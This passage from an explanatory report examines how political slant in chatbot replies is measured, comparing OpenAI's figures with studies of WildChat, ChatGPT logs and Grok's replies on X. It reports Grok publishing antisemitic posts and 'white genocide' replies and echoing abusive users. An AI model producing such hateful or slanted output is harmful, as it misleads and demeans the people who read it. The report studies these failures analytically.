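The last two rows show the worst case, in which every biased reply falls in that row's group. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible both with almost no bias in political replies and with a noticeable amount on the subjects people worry about most. The row for users who take a position matters because OpenAI's models did worst on emotionally charged questions. A sample of 30,000 replies would include only about 80 from such conversations.

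These limits are approximate because Zu counts conversations and OpenAI counts replies. Zu also classes a conversation as political if even one message is, and the labelling model tended to label borderline messages as political. Both probably overstate the political share, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

The date of the sample matters too. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, the political share of American conversations in WildChat rose by 3.9 percentage points. Among those political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points. A sample from a week with little political news would contain fewer of the exchanges most likely to produce a biased reply.

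In Zu's data, conversations that people had published were almost six times as likely to be political as those in WildChat, and about 19 times as likely to include a political position taken by the user. The two collections cover different products, which may explain some of the gap, but people also seem more likely to share contentious exchanges.

Surveys also suggest that political use is fairly uncommon. In one that Zu cites, only a small minority of Americans said they used chatbots for news or political information. Zu also cites international surveys in which such use was uneven and mostly practical. But a survey question about news will miss much of what Zu counted, because about a quarter of the political messages asked for help with writing or processing documents, which few people would describe as getting the news.

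### Grading replies to real political questions

Another study of real conversations found slant far more often. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took political questions from a large log of ChatGPT conversations and had three language models classify the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies. Of the 883 replies that all three models graded, at least two models rated 80.8 per cent neutral, 12.8 per cent liberal and 6.5 per cent conservative.

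If about 19 per cent of political replies lean one way and 3.3 per cent of conversations are political, about 0.6 per cent of all conversations contain a leaning reply, which is more than 60 times OpenAI's limit.

Some of the gap could be real, because OpenAI's newer models may be more balanced than GPT-3.5. But the two studies also counted different things. OpenAI doesn't count a one-sided answer as biased if the user asked for one, while the three judges only had to decide whether a reply was liberal or conservative. They classed 59.4 per cent of Grok's replies to requests for alternate histories about the Nazis as conservative, which may reflect the request as much as the model. The judges agreed only modestly with one another, and all three came from companies whose models they were judging.

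Five newer models from other companies answered the same questions, and all five gave a higher share of liberal replies than the original GPT models, from 16.6 per cent for DeepSeek to 29.6 per cent for Mistral. Grok gave the highest share of conservative replies, at 13.4 per cent, so its net lean looks small only because its liberal and conservative replies partly cancel out. These results are better evidence about ordinary use than quiz results, because real users wrote the questions.

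Tests that use only difficult questions and count several faults together produce much higher figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. This does not conflict with OpenAI's 0.01 per cent, because Forum AI's test covered only election questions and counted an answer with a factual error but no slant as a failure.

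### What people ask Grok on X

Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders can sample them without the company's help. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and labelled them with a language model. Politics was a topic in 38.0 per cent of the pairs, more than ten times its share in WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Even if Grok and ChatGPT were equally slanted on politics, a random Grok reply on X would be much more likely to be slanted than a random ChatGPT reply.

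The most common requests to Grok were for information (36.6 per cent), followed by checks on whether a claim was true (17.8 per cent) and attempts to start or win an argument (12.5 per cent). Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply got no likes or reposts, so the few that went viral in July reached far more people than most.

Bobek and colleagues did not assess whether the replies were accurate or slanted. They also had to drop any pair in which the request or the reply was no longer available, so the sample excludes posts that a company or an embarrassed user had deleted. The study period includes Grok's "white genocide" replies in May but ends almost six weeks before its antisemitic posts.

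In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined Grok's answers to a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked it to verify a post. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts true, so it was not simply agreeing with users who doubted the posts. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link, which makes it hard for readers to spot a slanted choice of evidence. By August, 11.5 per cent of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available.

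### Fact-checks by party

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analyzed about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

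The gap in verdicts would be evidence of slant only if the two parties' posts were equally accurate, and there is some reason to think they were not. In X's Community Notes, users write corrections, and X displays those that people with different rating histories find helpful. These notes flagged twice as many misleading posts by Republicans as by Democrats, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. That comparison does not depend on a chatbot or professional fact-checkers, though Mosleh worked on both studies. Users also choose which posts to question, and supporters of both parties questioned Republican posts more.

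A better test of slant would compare Grok's errors on each party's posts. Wrongly rejecting accurate Republican posts more often than accurate Democratic ones would show a slant, but overall agreement rates cannot reveal this. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found a much smaller gap, 57.9 against 59.3 per cent. Samples this small would also leave few errors to compare.

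### The missing count of the July posts

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting Grok's hateful replies in July 2025. It covers 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October. Software that detects abusive language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, and classed none as a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

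Grok did publish antisemitic attacks on 8 July, so either the sample missed them or the software failed to recognize them. The sample may have missed them because the team was collecting only about 150 conversations for every six hours in July, half the usual rate, which would give about 400 from the 16 hours between the faulty update and the shutdown. X may also have removed the worst posts before the team could collect them, which is why Migliarini and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound. Alternatively, the software might have failed to flag a calmly worded post praising Hitler.

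Renault and colleagues report that fact-checks made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in eight months, or some 60,000 in an average 16 hours. At that volume, 600 antisemitic replies would have been 1 per cent of the total. But traffic was probably heavier than average that day, and there is no public count of the antisemitic replies, so their actual share can't be calculated.

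Three people read all 366 flagged replies and found that most of the abuse followed a request to play a character or answered a user who was already abusive. One of the insulting replies dates from March, so either Grok already had instructions like those xAI later blamed, or the model tends to copy hostile users without such instructions.

### Slant that a count can miss

A user who doesn't know what a reply has left out is unlikely to complain or post a screenshot. A grader may notice the omission, but a yes-or-no count includes it only if the grader considers it serious enough to mark the reply as biased. Suppose a chatbot always makes one party's case slightly better than the other's. If the slant in each reply is too small for graders to mark it as biased, the reported rate of bias will be zero, even though every political reply leans the same way.

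An average over all replies also doesn't show how the slanted ones are distributed among users. It is the same whether one person gets a hundred biased replies or a hundred people get one each. At the limit of one in 330, someone who asks ten political questions a week could get a biased reply about every eight months, while the average user would get one every seven and a half years.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether slanted models change people's minds by having 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with various models for three minutes at a time. When the models were not told to take a side, the conversations had no detectable effect on people's views, even though the team had chosen models that leaned clearly left or right on the topic. Telling a model to argue for one side increased the effect by 10.6 percentage points.

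That is reassuring about a single ordinary conversation, but it does not show what happens to someone who consults the same chatbot about politics for years. Small effects might accumulate or fade between conversations. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over a long period, with some using a more balanced chatbot for comparison.
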